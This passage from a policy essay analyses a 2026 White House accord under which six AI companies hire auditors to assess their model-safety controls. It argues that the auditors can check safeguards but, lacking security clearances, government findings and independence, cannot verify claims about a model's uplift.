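On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company sets up controls to monitor its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a board committee oversees the results. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry risks. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding.

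The six companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies' minimum standards for technical controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor who started promptly might spend the first month without an agreed standard to audit against.

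These auditors could do half of the job well. They are supposed to assess whether a company's controls work, and a misuse safety case needs that evidence to support its claims about safeguards and catching attackers. The NSA's benchmark does not test those claims. The auditors could also record every change to a classifier and warn when an earlier government finding no longer applies to the product.

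The auditors can't do the other half as things stand. Mascellino's account of the two-page accord doesn't mention security clearances or access to government findings. Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board and have no stated duty to inform the public. Mascellino doesn't list nuclear weapons among the risks, so the audit may not cover the subject on which outsiders most need a reader with a security clearance. The company also hires the auditor, so a firm that hopes to keep its client has a reason to accept "the NSA had no concern" without asking what the words meant.

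The government could fix much of this without a new law. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, whose task force agreed the deadlines with the companies, is well placed to ask the agencies to give a few auditors security clearances and show them the findings on the models they audit. The companies would have to let those auditors publish a statement on whether the secret evidence supports the safety case, and the agencies would have to accept a statement that it doesn't. Until both agree, an accord auditor can confirm that Kestrel's safeguards work, but will have to accept claims about its uplift without seeing the evidence.
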